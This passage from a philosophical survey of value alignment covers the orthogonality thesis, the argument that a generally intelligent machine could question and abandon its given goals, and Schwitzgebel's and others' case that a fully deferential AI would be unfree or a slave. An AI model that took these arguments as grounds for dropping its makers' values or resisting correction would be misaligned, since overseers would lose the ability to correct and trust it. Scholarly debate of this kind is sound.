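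Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports this reply. As *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) explains, the thesis holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. If so, a machine could keep the goals its makers gave it no matter how intelligent it was. This offers limited reassurance, since the thesis equally allows for a highly intelligent machine with terrible goals.

Tubert and Tiehen could answer that the orthogonality thesis uses a narrower notion of intelligence than theirs. The philosopher Vincent Müller and a co-author argue that the thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends. The fear that machines will escape human control, they argue, depends on general intelligence, which might also allow a machine to question its ends. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the thesis doesn't apply to real-world intelligence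 at all.

Even if Tubert and Tiehen are right, a machine that can question its ends may still keep them. Their argument makes it doubtful that anyone could guarantee alignment, but calling alignment impossible is too strong. Parents can't guarantee that their children will keep the values they were taught either, yet many children keep most of them. The comparison is less reassuring if one machine could do far more damage than one child.

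Not every change of values would be for the worse. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider arguments that people should trust some of their values less because evolution produced them. For example, someone might conclude that she cares too little about strangers only because her ancestors did better by favouring their relatives. If a machine found such an argument convincing, its makers would have to decide whether they wanted it to keep their present values or improve on them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, a free machine would have a decent chance of agreeing with people about them. It does not claim that agreement is certain, because nobody has settled what those truths are or how a person or a machine would discover them.

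The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Safety and Alignment*, objects to alignment even if it succeeds. His example is Klara, the artificial companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who is intelligent, affectionate and entirely deferential to her owners. Schwitzgebel thinks nobody should build such a being, because her makers would have created a person who can't value herself as an equal. A machine that understood its freedom but never used it would answer Tubert and Tiehen, but Schwitzgebel would call it a slave if it were a person.
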